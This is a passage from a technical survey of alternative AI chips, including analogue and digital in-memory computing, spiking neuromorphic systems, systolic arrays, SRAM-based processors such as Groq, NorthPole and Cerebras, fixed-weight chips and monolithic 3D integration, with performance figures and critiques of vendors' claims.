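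The cells are also large, at about one square micrometre each. A compressed cache like the one assumed for Mistral Large 4 would contain about 2.1 billion numbers for a single agent conversation of 68,000 tokens. At one cell per number, it would cover 21 square centimetres, two and a half times the area of the largest chip that lithography can print.

### Peking University's equation solver

A crossbar can also work backwards. Amplifiers feed its outputs back into the array until the voltages settle at the values that produce a given set of currents. In the notation of Mannocci and colleagues, the result is

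v = −G⁻¹ i

which solves a system of equations in one step, where standard digital methods need about N³ operations. But errors in the conductances can distort the solution badly, and slicing can't fix this as it can for multiplication, because the inverse of a sum is not the sum of the inverses.

In 2025, Zhong Sun's group at Peking University combined a rough analogue solution with repeated corrections. The method resembles solving 3x = 1 when you know only that the inverse of 3 is about 0.3. The first answer is 0.3, and multiplying it by 3 gives 0.9, which is 0.1 too small. Multiplying that shortfall by 0.3 gives a correction of 0.03, so the second answer is 0.33, and the third is 0.333. The inverse can be imprecise as long as the multiplication that finds the shortfall is accurate.

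The group did both steps on resistive memory chips with 3 bits per cell, and used bit slicing for the accurate multiplications. It solved problems with 16-by-16 matrices to a precision of 24 bits, comparable to that of the 32-bit numbers used in ordinary scientific computing. *Toward memristive in-memory computing* describes an earlier demonstration by Zidan and colleagues, who used slicing for multiplication and got 16-bit precision from a 1-bit array of 16 by 3 cells.

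The group estimates that its approach could have 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of the best digital processors at the same precision. This estimate is projected from a small experiment and applies to solving matrix equations, which language models don't do during inference. Some training methods do solve them, but the matrices typically have thousands of rows instead of the experiment's 16. For AI hardware, the result is mainly useful as evidence that analogue arrays can be precise.

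### The Peking University phase-change chip

In July 2026 another Peking University team, led by Yang Yuchao, described in *Science* a phase-change chip that uses drift as part of the computation. According to *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), the chip runs neural dynamical systems, in which a neural network calculates how fast something is changing and a solver follows the change over time.

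The solver has to set the size of its steps. If a quantity starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate equal to its own value, a single step of 0.1 gives 0.9, while the true value is 0.9048. Halving the step cuts the error of that step to about a quarter but doubles the number of steps. A conventional solver therefore takes a step, estimates the error, and repeats the step with a smaller size if the error exceeds the permitted limit. On a digital chip, each attempt requires more arithmetic and more data transfer between memory and processor.

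Yang's team moved this search into the memory cells. 刁 (2026) explains in *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世* that the chip encodes the step size as the conductance of a phase-change cell. That conductance drifts predictably within a certain time window, so the step size changes by itself and the chip needs fewer digital calculations and comparisons to find a suitable one. Other phase-change cells, which have several conductance levels, store the neural network's weights and multiply by them in the usual way.

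Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) describes a chip that uses a 40-nanometre process and runs at 50 megahertz. Its two kinds of array together cover 0.28 square millimetres. Each integration step passes through nine pipeline stages, and one iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds with an error tolerance of 10⁻⁷.

| Compared with | Speed | Power |
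|---|---|---|
| Specialised chips for the same kind of calculation | 3.82 to 36.27 times as fast | 11.75 to 24.73 times lower |
| NVIDIA A100, whole task | 50.38 to 478.18 times as fast | |

The second row's task was to reconstruct the folded surface of the cortex for medical imaging. The system deforms a mesh of points until it fits the folds. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reports that a complete reconstruction takes less than half a second. The speed relative to the A100 depends on the workload. According to the paper's abstract, the end-to-end times come from both hardware measurements and simulations.

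This result does not imply that a language model would run 478 times as fast. A transformer passes each token through a fixed sequence of layers and has no step size to search for, so it would not use the chip's most original part. Drift in the arrays that store the model's weights would again be an error.

The chip is also tiny by the standards of language models. Even if each weight fitted in the smallest possible cell, 4 F², the 0.28 square millimetres would hold only 44 million weights. A model with 100 billion weights would need at least 2,300 times that area, plus room for the converters and the connections between arrays.

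The A100 is also a weak baseline here. It dates from 2020, and a solver that takes many small steps in sequence probably leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic units idle. A language model running large batches uses a GPU much more fully. NDTV Profit's *China Unveils Brain Chip Claimed To Be Up To 478x Faster* notes that the chip is for neuroscience and isn't meant to replace general-purpose GPUs.

The university's claim that the chip matches the speed of the human brain rests on its millisecond timing, which is about as long as a spike lasts. That timing doesn't measure how much the chip computes and has no bearing on the brain estimates discussed earlier. The comparison with specialised chips is more useful because those chips were built for the same kind of problem. It suggests that physical effects can usefully replace digital steps when the calculation happens to match the physics. 刁 reports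 that a commentary in *Science* describes potential uses in clinical imaging and robotics.

### Digital arithmetic in SRAM

Digital in-memory computing avoids noise, drift and analogue converters. In a typical SRAM design, a small logic gate beside each cell multiplies the stored bit by one bit of the input, and a tree of adders sums the products. The array multiplies a weight w by 6 (110 in binary) in three passes, which contribute 0, 2w and 4w. The result is exact, so a model produces the same outputs as on any other digital chip with the same number format.

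Single arrays can be very efficient. In 2022, TSMC reported 254 × 10¹² operations per second per watt for a digital array with 4-bit numbers in its 5-nanometre process, compared with about 15 × 10¹² for the reference accelerator at 4 bits. Figures for single arrays exclude most of the hardware that surrounds the array in a working system. *AnalogNets* (2021) cites an earlier SRAM array with 351 × 10¹² operations per second per watt, but its total speed was only 0.37 × 10¹² operations per second. Matching the peak speed of one Rubin chip would take about 47,000 of those arrays, plus hardware to supply them with data.

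Complete products show smaller gains. The Dutch company Axelera reports that its Metis chip, which is meant for cameras and other devices outside data centres, performs 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. That is twice the reference accelerator's figure, though Metis uses an older manufacturing process.

The American company d-Matrix sells a card for language models, Corsair, whose 2 GB of SRAM also does the arithmetic. The company claims a memory bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, almost eight times that of a Rubin chip, but 100 GB of weights would fill 50 cards. It also claims that a rack of these cards can run Llama 3 with 70 billion weights at 2 milliseconds per token, or 500 tokens per second for each user. A single Rubin chip could read 70 GB of weights in 3.6 milliseconds, so the claimed speed per user is less than twice what one conventional chip's bandwidth allows.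 At this speed, communication between cards and layers causes more delay than multiplication by the weights.

### Arithmetic in DRAM and HBM

DRAM would hold far more weights than SRAM, but Leroux and colleagues note that DRAM designs can work on relatively few cells at once. Manufacturers have therefore put arithmetic units next to the banks, the separately controlled sections of a DRAM die. These units can read many banks together, while a processor outside the stack can read only a few at full speed at a time.

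Samsung announced HBM-PIM, an HBM2 stack with such units, in 2021. It reported about 2.5 times the performance and over 60% less energy use when the stack was paired with an existing Xilinx accelerator. The units took up space, so the stack held 6 GB instead of 8. SK Hynix put similar units into graphics memory and has shown prototype cards running language models. By the mid-2020s, neither design had become a standard part of data-centre accelerators. DRAM processes make slow transistors, the added heat makes the cells leak charge faster, and programmers have to decide which work goes to the memory.

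The gain is also largest when there are few users. HBM-PIM's units can read data about four times as fast as the stack can send it to a processor, so with one user the stack could produce tokens up to four times as fast. But the units perform 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is just enough to use each 16-bit weight once per read, so they don't benefit from batching. A GPU with ordinary HBM does, and with a dense model and more than four users it produces more tokens in total.

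## Chips that compute with spikes

In-memory processors bring the arithmetic closer to the weights, but most still use every weight for every input. Spiking chips also keep weights close to the arithmetic, but their units imitate neurons, and a weight is used only when a spike reaches it. Their designers hope this will leave most weights unused at any moment.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

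The usual model is much simpler than the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has one changing number, its voltage v, which the chip updates at every time step:

v(t+1) = a·v(t) + Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if input i has just spiked and 0 if it hasn't, wᵢ is the weight of that input, and a is a number slightly below 1 that makes the voltage leak away. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and v returns to zero. Suppose a is 0.9, the threshold is 1, and the neuron has two inputs, A with a weight of 0.6 and B with a weight of 0.5.

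| Step | Incoming spike | New voltage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.60 | |
| 2 | None | 0.54 | |
| 3 | None | 0.49 | |
| 4 | B | 0.44 + 0.50 = 0.94 | |
| 5 | A | 0.84 + 0.60 = 1.44 | Spike, voltage returns to 0 |

If B had spiked at step 2, the voltage would have reached 1.04 and the neuron would have fired three steps earlier. So the neuron responds most strongly to spikes that arrive close together. Because sᵢ is always 0 or 1, the chip either adds the weight or does nothing, and never has to multiply a weight by an input.

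### How spikes travel between cores

*The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a spiking chip from Dresden and Manchester with 152 small processor cores. Each core has 128 kilobytes of SRAM for its program, neurons and weights. A timer wakes the cores at every step, typically once a millisecond. Each core takes the spikes that arrived during the previous step, adds the matching weights to its neurons, updates the voltages, and sends a packet for every neuron that fires.

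A basic packet has 40 bits and carries the sender's identity, not a list of destinations. Routers look up the sender in a table and copy the packet wherever the route branches, so a neuron with thousands of targets sends one packet per spike. A silent neuron causes no traffic, weight reads or additions. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a dense processor does a million multiplications, while a spiking chip does 20,000 additions if 2% of the inputs spike.

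Power doesn't fall in the same proportion, because an idle chip still uses some. SpiNNaker2 draws 75 milliwatts with its cores off, 235 with them asleep at low voltage, and 1,248 when they all run a general-purpose benchmark at high voltage. In a test with a gesture-recognition network of 7,859 neurons, the low-voltage setting used the most energy, 2.0 joules compared with 1.0 at high voltage, because it took three times as long. Raising a core's voltage only when it had received many spikes used the least energy, 0.74 joules.

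Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has specialised circuits for neurons and synapses where SpiNNaker2 uses software. Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha (2026), in *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2*, extend the roofline idea to it:

time per step ≥ max(neuron updates, synaptic operations, weight reads, traffic, synchronisation)

Each of the first three terms is the time taken by the busiest core, and the traffic term is the time taken by the busiest link, so a step can be slow even when most of the chip is idle. With a simple rectangular arrangement of cores, the time for a communication-bound layer grows faster than the layer's size.

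### When spikes save energy

In a dense network, each connection needs one multiplication and one addition per input. In a spiking network, it needs one addition for every spike that the sending neuron produces while the network processes that input. The spiking network uses less energy if

spikes per neuron < energy of one dense multiplication and addition / energy of one synaptic event

*Attacking the Spike* (2022) bases its energy estimates on 4.6 pJ for a 32-bit multiplication and addition and 0.9 pJ for an addition alone, so a spiking network uses less energy than an ordinary one only below 5.1 spikes per neuron. By this estimate, ordinary image classifiers use 1.8 to 12.6 times as much energy as the paper's spiking ones.

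The calculation leaves out data movement and compares spikes with 32-bit numbers, which few people now use for inference. *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023) objects to such baselines and argues that a spiking network run for T steps is comparable to an ordinary network with T-bit numbers. The comparison is even less favorable to the spiking network if it only counts spikes, because five steps can then represent only the values 0 to 5, which fit in three bits.

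*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares spiking networks with equivalent low-precision ones and includes the energy used to move data. Under typical conditions and with five time steps, the spiking network uses less energy only if fewer than 5.7% of its neurons spike per step. That limit equals 0.29 spikes per neuron for each input, about an eighteenth of the simpler estimate.

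Hala Point, Intel's largest spiking system, gives a rough energy figure for a complete machine. It can do 380 trillion synaptic operations per second, according to The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes the Neuromorphic AI Envelope with Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024), and draws at most 2,600 watts, or 6.8 pJ per operation. An A100 uses 105 pJ per 8-bit weight when it fetches the weight from HBM for a single token, so Hala Point would use the same energy at 15 spikes per neuron. The reference accelerator uses 0.26 pJ per weight with large batches, and to match that, a neuron on Hala Point could spike only once in 26 inputs.

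The Next Platform also reports that Hala Point performs 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt on sparse networks, twice the reference accelerator's figure. The total of 20 × 10¹⁵ operations per second is 26 times the sum of 380 trillion multiplications and 380 trillion additions, so most of the operations counted must be ones the machine skips.

Measurements on SpiNNaker2 also show how much the comparison depends on reusing weights. Scholze and colleagues ran dense 8-bit layers, without spikes, on their chip and on an A100:

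| Layer | SpiNNaker2 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix times vector (smaller of two) | 0.064 mJ, 0.11 ms | 1.33 mJ, 0.012 ms |
| Matrix times matrix (larger of two) | 17.1 mJ, 24.5 ms | 4.2 mJ, 0.034 ms |

The GPU draws over 100 watts to process a single vector, which is very little work. Given a matrix of inputs, it uses each weight many times, so it needs a quarter of SpiNNaker2's energy and finishes 720 times as fast.

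Connecting a spiking chip to other equipment can also cancel its energy savings. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), one SpiNNaker2 chip used 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules to simulate a small network, orders of magnitude less than a consumer CPU or GPU. But interfacing with the chip took 10 to 100 times more energy than interfacing with the CPU or GPU.

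### The largest systems

Intel installed Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024. Zhejiang University in China built Darwin Monkey, also called Wukong. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports its totals. The largest SpiNNaker2 machine is in Dresden. Its neuron count and power below are the single-chip figures multiplied by 35,000, so the power excludes cooling and other equipment.

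| System | Chips | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1,152 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Up to 2.6 kW |
| Darwin Monkey | 960 | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 2 kW |
| SpiNNaker2, Dresden | 35,000 | About 5 billion | | 8 to 77 kW |

What these machines have run is much more modest than their capacities. Intel designed Hala Point for research on tasks such as video, speech and wireless communication, and Ericsson has applied Loihi 2 chips to telecom networks. Hala Point's designers compare its neuron count to that of an owl's brain but say it isn't meant for modelling brains, according to All About Industries' *Hala Point Intel builds the largest neuromorphic network to date*. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a simulation of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons.

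Zhejiang University reports that Darwin Monkey runs a "brain-inspired" DeepSeek language model and simulates the brains of roundworms, zebrafish, mice and macaques at various scales, but it gives no test scores or speeds for the model or the simulations. Scholze and colleagues are still developing the software for running large networks across the whole Dresden machine.

A neuron count doesn't measure capability, since a network has the same number of neurons before and after training. Hala Point also has only about 111 synapses per neuron, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 in the brain. The Next Platform calculates that 87 Hala Points, drawing 226 kilowatts, would have as many neurons as a human brain. Matching the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would take 780 to 7,800 Hala Points, drawing 2 to 20 megawatts.

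Memory limits these machines more than speed does. A single Hala Point could process more than 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, which is within the range for the whole human brain, but it has room for only about 0.01 to 0.13% of the brain's synapses. Its chips have 31 MB of SRAM each, or 36 GB in total, as much as one HBM4 stack. It can read that memory at 16,000 terabytes per second, but a model with 100 billion 8-bit weights would fill almost three Hala Points.

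### Language models

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a language model with 370 million weights to Intel's chip. Most of its weight matrices contain only three values (a positive number, its negative and zero), so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. A fixed-size memory replaces attention, so the model needs no KV cache that grows with the text. Its units send whole numbers, which Intel calls graded spikes, so the model isn't a spiking network in the strict sense.

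The team put each of the model's 24 blocks on its own chip. For comparison, they ran Qwen2.5, a transformer with 500 million weights, on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras.

| | Loihi 2 | Qwen2.5 on Jetson |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated per second | 41.5 | 12.6 to 15.4 |
| Energy per generated token | 405 mJ | 785 to 1,200 mJ |
| Energy per token of the prompt | 3.7 mJ | 4.4 to 17.9 mJ |
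| Average score on six language tests | 39.8% | 51.1% |

The smaller model does much worse than Qwen. It scores less than 7 points above chance, which is about 33% on these multiple-choice tests, while Qwen scores 18 points above chance. Much of the gap probably comes from training, since an older transformer with 370 million weights scored only 41.1%. The score for the Loihi 2 version comes from a simulation on a GPU.

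The energy comparison has weaknesses too. Qwen ran with 16-bit weights, although smaller formats are common, and the Loihi 2 figures leave out the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. The team calls its results preliminary and expects to improve them. They had estimated 59 millijoules per generated token from tests on one chip, but the 24-chip system used seven times as much.

The 405 millijoules work out to about 1,100 pJ per weight, ten times what an A100 uses to fetch an 8-bit weight from HBM. During generation, only one of the 24 chips works at a time, and the others draw power while they wait. When the system reads a prompt, all the chips work at once on different tokens, and the energy falls to 10 pJ per weight.

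Abreu and colleagues also report that a similar-sized transformer on an H100 used at least 5.5 joules per token. This figure is a poor measure of the GPU's efficiency because the test produced only about 22 tokens per second. The GPU could read the model's 0.74 GB of weights from memory more than 2,500 times per second, so most of the time must have gone to something other than reading weights.

SpiNNaker2 has run a different kind of language model, a recurrent network whose units send a value only when it crosses a threshold. Scholze and colleagues report that the chip used 65 millijoules per inference, compared with 1,190 millijoules on an A100 that handled one input at a time, but took eight times as long.

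Larger spiking language models exist only on conventional hardware. SpikeGPT, from 2023, had up to 216 million weights. In 2025 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences made SpikingBrain-7B by converting a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and training it further on GPUs. They reported that it kept nearly 90% of the original's performance, but they calculated its energy savings from the number of operations and didn't measure them on a spiking chip.

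### The device with 10,000 times fewer calculations

In August 2026, Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* reported that a device needed 10,000 times fewer calculations than a transformer to detect irregular heartbeats in electrocardiograms.

The device is a memtransistor, a transistor that also stores a state. Its response to repeated pulses grows when the voltage is in one direction, and starts strong and then fades when the voltage is in the other. Northwestern University's *AI gets a cerebellum* (2026) explains that the two responses balance during a regular heartbeat, so a change in rhythm stands out. The device detected abnormal rhythms within a fifth of a heartbeat, with over 98% accuracy.

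According to Live Science, the team measured individual memtransistors and then simulated a network of them, but the university's account suggests that they fed heart recordings into a physical device. Sangwan, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellum-Inspired Memtransistors Enable Emergent Differentiation for Hardware-Efficient Novelty Detection*, claim 10,000 times fewer operations, which is not the same as 10,000 times less energy. A transformer also uses far more computation than is needed to spot an irregular heartbeat. The result is promising for wearable monitors, but a language model can't ignore most of its input as a heart monitor can.

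### The dispute over scaling up

In *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a 2025 review in *Nature*, Dhireesha Kudithipudi and colleagues argue that the field is ready to build much larger systems and that sparse activity and communication without a central clock would help them scale. They also call for better software and closer cooperation between research groups and industry.

The main objection to spiking chips is that today's best models are dense and run very well on GPUs. Scholze and colleagues reply that AI models are becoming sparser, and that GPUs waste much of the potential saving because they need large, regular blocks of work. Mixture-of-experts models fit the trend towards sparsity, but they skip weights in large blocks, which GPUs can handle. A spiking chip, like an in-memory one, would still have to store the skipped weights. At one byte per weight, storing Mistral Large 4 would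 take about 34,000 Loihi 2 chips.

Sceptics also criticise the benchmarks. NeuroBench, a set of shared tests from universities and companies, is meant to make results comparable. It measures memory, sparsity and synaptic operations for algorithms, and has a separate track for measurements on real hardware. Timcheck and colleagues object that the algorithm measures leave out communication overhead, which can be large in big systems. Their own model's predictions of running times on Loihi 2 have a correlation of at least 0.97 with the actual times in the tests they report.

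*Constructive community race* (2025) describes a stricter test used in brain simulation, in which groups compare hardware on the same model of a small piece of cortex. For the first SpiNNaker machine, researchers measured power at the wall socket, including fans and power supplies, and divided the energy by the number of synaptic events. A similar test for language models would also need to hold output quality constant.

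Software is the least-answered objection so far. Timcheck and colleagues, who work at Intel, blame slow adoption partly on the variety of incompatible chips and programming tools, while GPUs have mature software and many experienced developers. SpiNNaker2's tools support only some types of neural-network layer, and its spiking software can't yet use the chip's external DRAM. In the gesture test, the memory for spikes was full after one second of input, so the test had to stop there, although the recordings last six seconds on average.

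## Dataflow, wafer-scale, 3D and optical processors

Processors that run ordinary neural networks but move data along shorter or simpler routes have found customers much sooner than spiking chips, which need new kinds of networks and new software. Google has used one such design, the systolic array, in its data centres for more than a decade.

### Systolic arrays

A systolic array is a grid of simple units. At every tick of the clock, each unit multiplies, adds, and passes numbers on to its neighbours. Suppose two tokens, with values (1, 2) and (3, 4), have to pass through a layer with four weights:

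```
[ 1  2 ]   [ 5  6 ]   [ 19  22 ]
[ 3  4 ] × [ 7  8 ] = [ 43  50 ]
```

Each unit holds one weight. Each token's first value enters the top row from the left, and its second value enters the bottom row one tick later. Values move right and sums move down.

| Tick | Top left (5) | Top right (6) | Bottom left (7) | Bottom right (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = 19 | |
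| 3 | | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = 43 | 6 + 2×8 = 22 |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4×8 = 50 |

The four results leave from the bottom row, and no partial sum goes back to memory. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in use since 2015, has a 256 by 256 grid of units. It reads 256 input values per tick and does 65,536 multiplications with them. The matrix units in GPUs also reuse numbers within a block, though NVIDIA doesn't publish their exact wiring.

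This saves energy near the arithmetic units, but the weights still come from HBM, so memory bandwidth limits TPUs, like GPUs, when they generate text for a single user.

### Groq's fixed timetable

Some processors avoid HBM by keeping all the weights in SRAM. The American company Groq designed one called the language processing unit (LPU). On a GPU, the time data takes to arrive varies with the traffic on the chip. Groq's compiler, which translates a model into instructions, schedules in advance the clock cycle in which each number leaves memory and the one in which it reaches an arithmetic unit. The schedule also covers transfers between chips, so hundreds of LPUs can work in step without waiting for one another.

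In December 2025 NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder Jonathan Ross, its president and some of its engineers. The price was $13.0 billion at closing and another $4.0 billion within a year, according to NVIDIA's annual report as cited in The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Many reports call the deal a $20 billion acquisition, a description that originated with CNBC. Neither company commented on it, according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia expands AI empire with Groq licensing deal, poaching startup's top execs*. NVIDIA describes the deal as a non-exclusive licence, and Groq still sells inference.

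NVIDIA's version, the Groq 3 LPX, went into production in August 2026 with 256 chips per rack. NVIDIA reports a median of 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, at a context of 100,000 tokens. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* cautions that the test used a private pre-release service, whereas the slower competitors were public services with real customers. Nebius is the first cloud company to deploy the racks.

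NVIDIA sells the racks to supplement its GPUs. According to NVIDIA, Rubin GPUs process the prompt and handle attention, while the LPUs run the feed-forward and expert layers, which hold most of a model's weights. This keeps the KV cache in HBM, which has room for it. Limited memory was Groq's main weakness as an independent company. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) argues that the small SRAM made tokens per watt unworkably low for most large installations.

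### IBM's NorthPole

NorthPole, a research prototype from IBM, also has no external memory for weights. Each chip has 256 cores, and each core has its own memory beside its arithmetic units. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 chips, each on its own card. IBM's Granite 3.3 model, with 8 billion 4-bit weights, takes up 84 of the cards, with two for each of its 40 layers and four for the output. After two weeks of fine-tuning on eight GPUs, the 4-bit version averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the original.

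The system produces a token every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 357 per second, for each of 28 users. It draws 10 kilowatts, of which the six host servers would use 3.7 even when idle. Each user has a context of only 2,048 tokens, and doubling this halves the number of users, because the caches share the SRAM with the weights. All 28 contexts together total 57,000 tokens, less than the 68,000 in a typical AI agent's prompt.

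A rack's total bandwidth can be a misleading guide to how fast it produces each token. DeBole and colleagues give 3.7 petabytes per second for the whole rack (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). But each token passes through the cards one after another, so at any moment it benefits from the bandwidth of only one card or a few. At one card's 13 terabytes per second, reading the model's 4 GB of weights takes 0.3 milliseconds, about a ninth of the time per token. The rest of the time goes to other work, such as attention and passing results between cards.

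### Cerebras's wafer-scale chip

Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips. The American company Cerebras leaves it whole, with wiring across the gaps where the cuts would be. Xie, Nanos and Kan explain in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (2026) that the current wafer, the WSE-3, has 970,000 small cores, of which 900,000 are switched on. Defects are unavoidable on so much silicon, so the company routes the wiring around the faulty cores.

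The wafer's SRAM delivers 21 petabytes per second, and its arithmetic units perform 15.6 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit format. The advertised figure of 125 petaFLOP/s assumes that the chip can skip seven out of eight operations. The wafer needs 0.74 FLOP per byte to reach its peak, compared with 911 for the reference accelerator in 8-bit format. Generating text for one user is therefore compute-bound on the wafer.

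Its weak point is that only 150 gigabytes per second can leave the wafer, less than 1% of the bandwidth between a Rubin chip and its HBM. Lithography prints the same pattern 84 times across the wafer, so link circuits added at the edge would also appear in the middle, where they couldn't connect to anything outside. Cerebras therefore gives each wafer a few complete layers of a large model and sends only the activations between wafers.

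In May 2026 Cerebras used about 20 wafers to run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second, 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud service, which used GPUs. Reading 16 GB of active weights at the wafer's full memory bandwidth would take less than a microsecond, but each token took about a millisecond. More memory bandwidth would hardly help, since nearly all the time goes to other steps, such as moving results across and between wafers.

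The company's next system, the CS-4, arrived in August. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* reports that the wafer has the same transistor count, memory and manufacturing process as before, but runs at twice the clock speed. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, estimate that a rack of three wafers draws 125 to 135 kilowatts. Cerebras (2026) claims more than 1,000 tokens per second for models with over 10 trillion weights, but it extrapolated this figure from internal tests.

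Cerebras's most important customer is OpenAI, which has committed to buying 750 megawatts of computing capacity from it between 2026 and 2028. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). Whole tasks speed up less, probably because an agent also spends time on things like running programs. Cerebras (2026) reports that a set of legal, financial and engineering tasks finished 5.6 times as fast. Before the OpenAI deal, Cerebras depended on two customers in Abu Dhabi, G42 and a university, which together provided about 86% of its revenue in 2025.

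### Weights fixed in the circuit

The Canadian company Taalas builds a model's weights into the chip's transistors and wiring, so the chip doesn't have to read them from memory. Taalas reports over 17,000 tokens per second per user for its first chip, the HC1, which contains Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. That is about 3.5 times what a Rubin chip could reach with 4-bit weights if it used all its bandwidth. The HC1 stores its weights in 3 and 6 bits, which somewhat lowers the quality of its answers.

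Switching to a better model requires a new chip. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) puts the time from model to silicon at two months. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* notes that users can still adapt the model with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. The article also gives the company's simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-weight model, spread over several chips.

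AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). Chips with fixed weights are useless for training and make most sense for a model that very many people will use unchanged for a long time.

### How many chips a trillion weights need

A trillion 4-bit weights take up 500 GB. The table shows how many chips of each kind are needed to hold them, leaving no space for KV caches. The Groq figures come from NVIDIA. The HC1 figure assumes the same weight density as the existing chip.

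| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Chips needed | Their power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole | 224 MB, 192 for weights | 13 TB/s | 2,600 | 270 kW with servers |
| Groq 3 | 500 MB | 150 TB/s | 1,000 (four racks) | |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 12 | 300 kW |
| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion fixed weights | | 125 | |
| Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 2 | 4.6 kW |

DeBole and colleagues assign 440 NorthPole cards to a model with 120 billion weights. At that ratio, a model with a trillion weights would need about 3,700. Xie and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, needs at least about 20 wafers at its full context of a million tokens, and 40 with 256 requests at once. They estimate that an operator would have to spend over $20 million and supply a megawatt of power before the model could produce any output. At the power they give for a CS-4 rack, 40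 wafers would draw closer to 1.7 megawatts.

Xie and colleagues estimate that a wafer costs Cerebras around $20,000, while the parts of a complete system cost about $450,000, much of it for power delivery and cooling. They calculate that 24 of the company's earlier systems cost as much as five racks of NVIDIA's previous generation of GPUs. The racks hold 100 terabytes of HBM and can serve far more users than the 24 systems, but each at a much lower speed.

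Customers therefore pay for speed per user, and SRAM processors will probably supplement HBM-based processors for large models rather than replace them. The three generations of Cerebras's wafer held 18, 40 and 44 GB of SRAM. SRAM cells have now stopped shrinking, so the company is considering bonding a DRAM wafer on top of the existing one.

### Monolithic 3D chips

In monolithic 3D integration, the manufacturer builds each layer of memory or logic directly on the one below, instead of bonding finished pieces of silicon together. The vertical connections can be about as fine as the chip's ordinary wiring, while the through-silicon vias in an HBM stack are tens of micrometres apart. Having more connections increases the bandwidth between memory and the arithmetic circuits.

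Stacking layers of transistors is difficult because making good silicon transistors takes temperatures of up to about 1,000 °C, which would ruin the wiring and transistors underneath. The upper layers therefore need materials that form at lower temperatures, such as carbon nanotubes.

In December 2025 a team from four American universities and the chipmaker SkyWater presented a prototype 3D chip made in SkyWater's commercial factory. Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) describes a layer of silicon transistors with resistive memory and carbon-nanotube transistors above it, both added at no more than 415 °C. The amplifiers that read the memory are built into the stack. The design has four times the read bandwidth and computing throughput of a flat chip with the same area and delay.

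Larger numbers in the announcement come from simulations and projections. Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* (2025) gives the following results:

| Gain over flat chips | Basis |
|---|---|
| About 4 times | Early hardware tests |
| Up to 12 times | Simulations of taller chips, including work derived from Meta's LLaMA |
| 100 to 1,000 times in energy-delay product | Projection |

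The energy-delay product is the energy a task uses multiplied by the time it takes. A thousandfold improvement could therefore mean a chip that is about 32 times as fast and uses about 1/32 of the energy.

The flat chip used for comparison was also made with silicon and resistive memory. SkyWater's process has features of 90 to 130 nanometres, which leading chipmakers moved beyond about 20 years ago, so a fourfold gain at that size doesn't make the prototype competitive with a modern GPU. The team's claim to be first needs qualifying, because IEEE Spectrum's *First 3D Nanotube and RRAM ICs Come Out of Foundry* describes an earlier factory-made wafer with nanotube transistors and resistive memory. The new step is a complete memory array that drives digital logic, and it shows that an ordinary factory can carry out the process.

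### Computing with light

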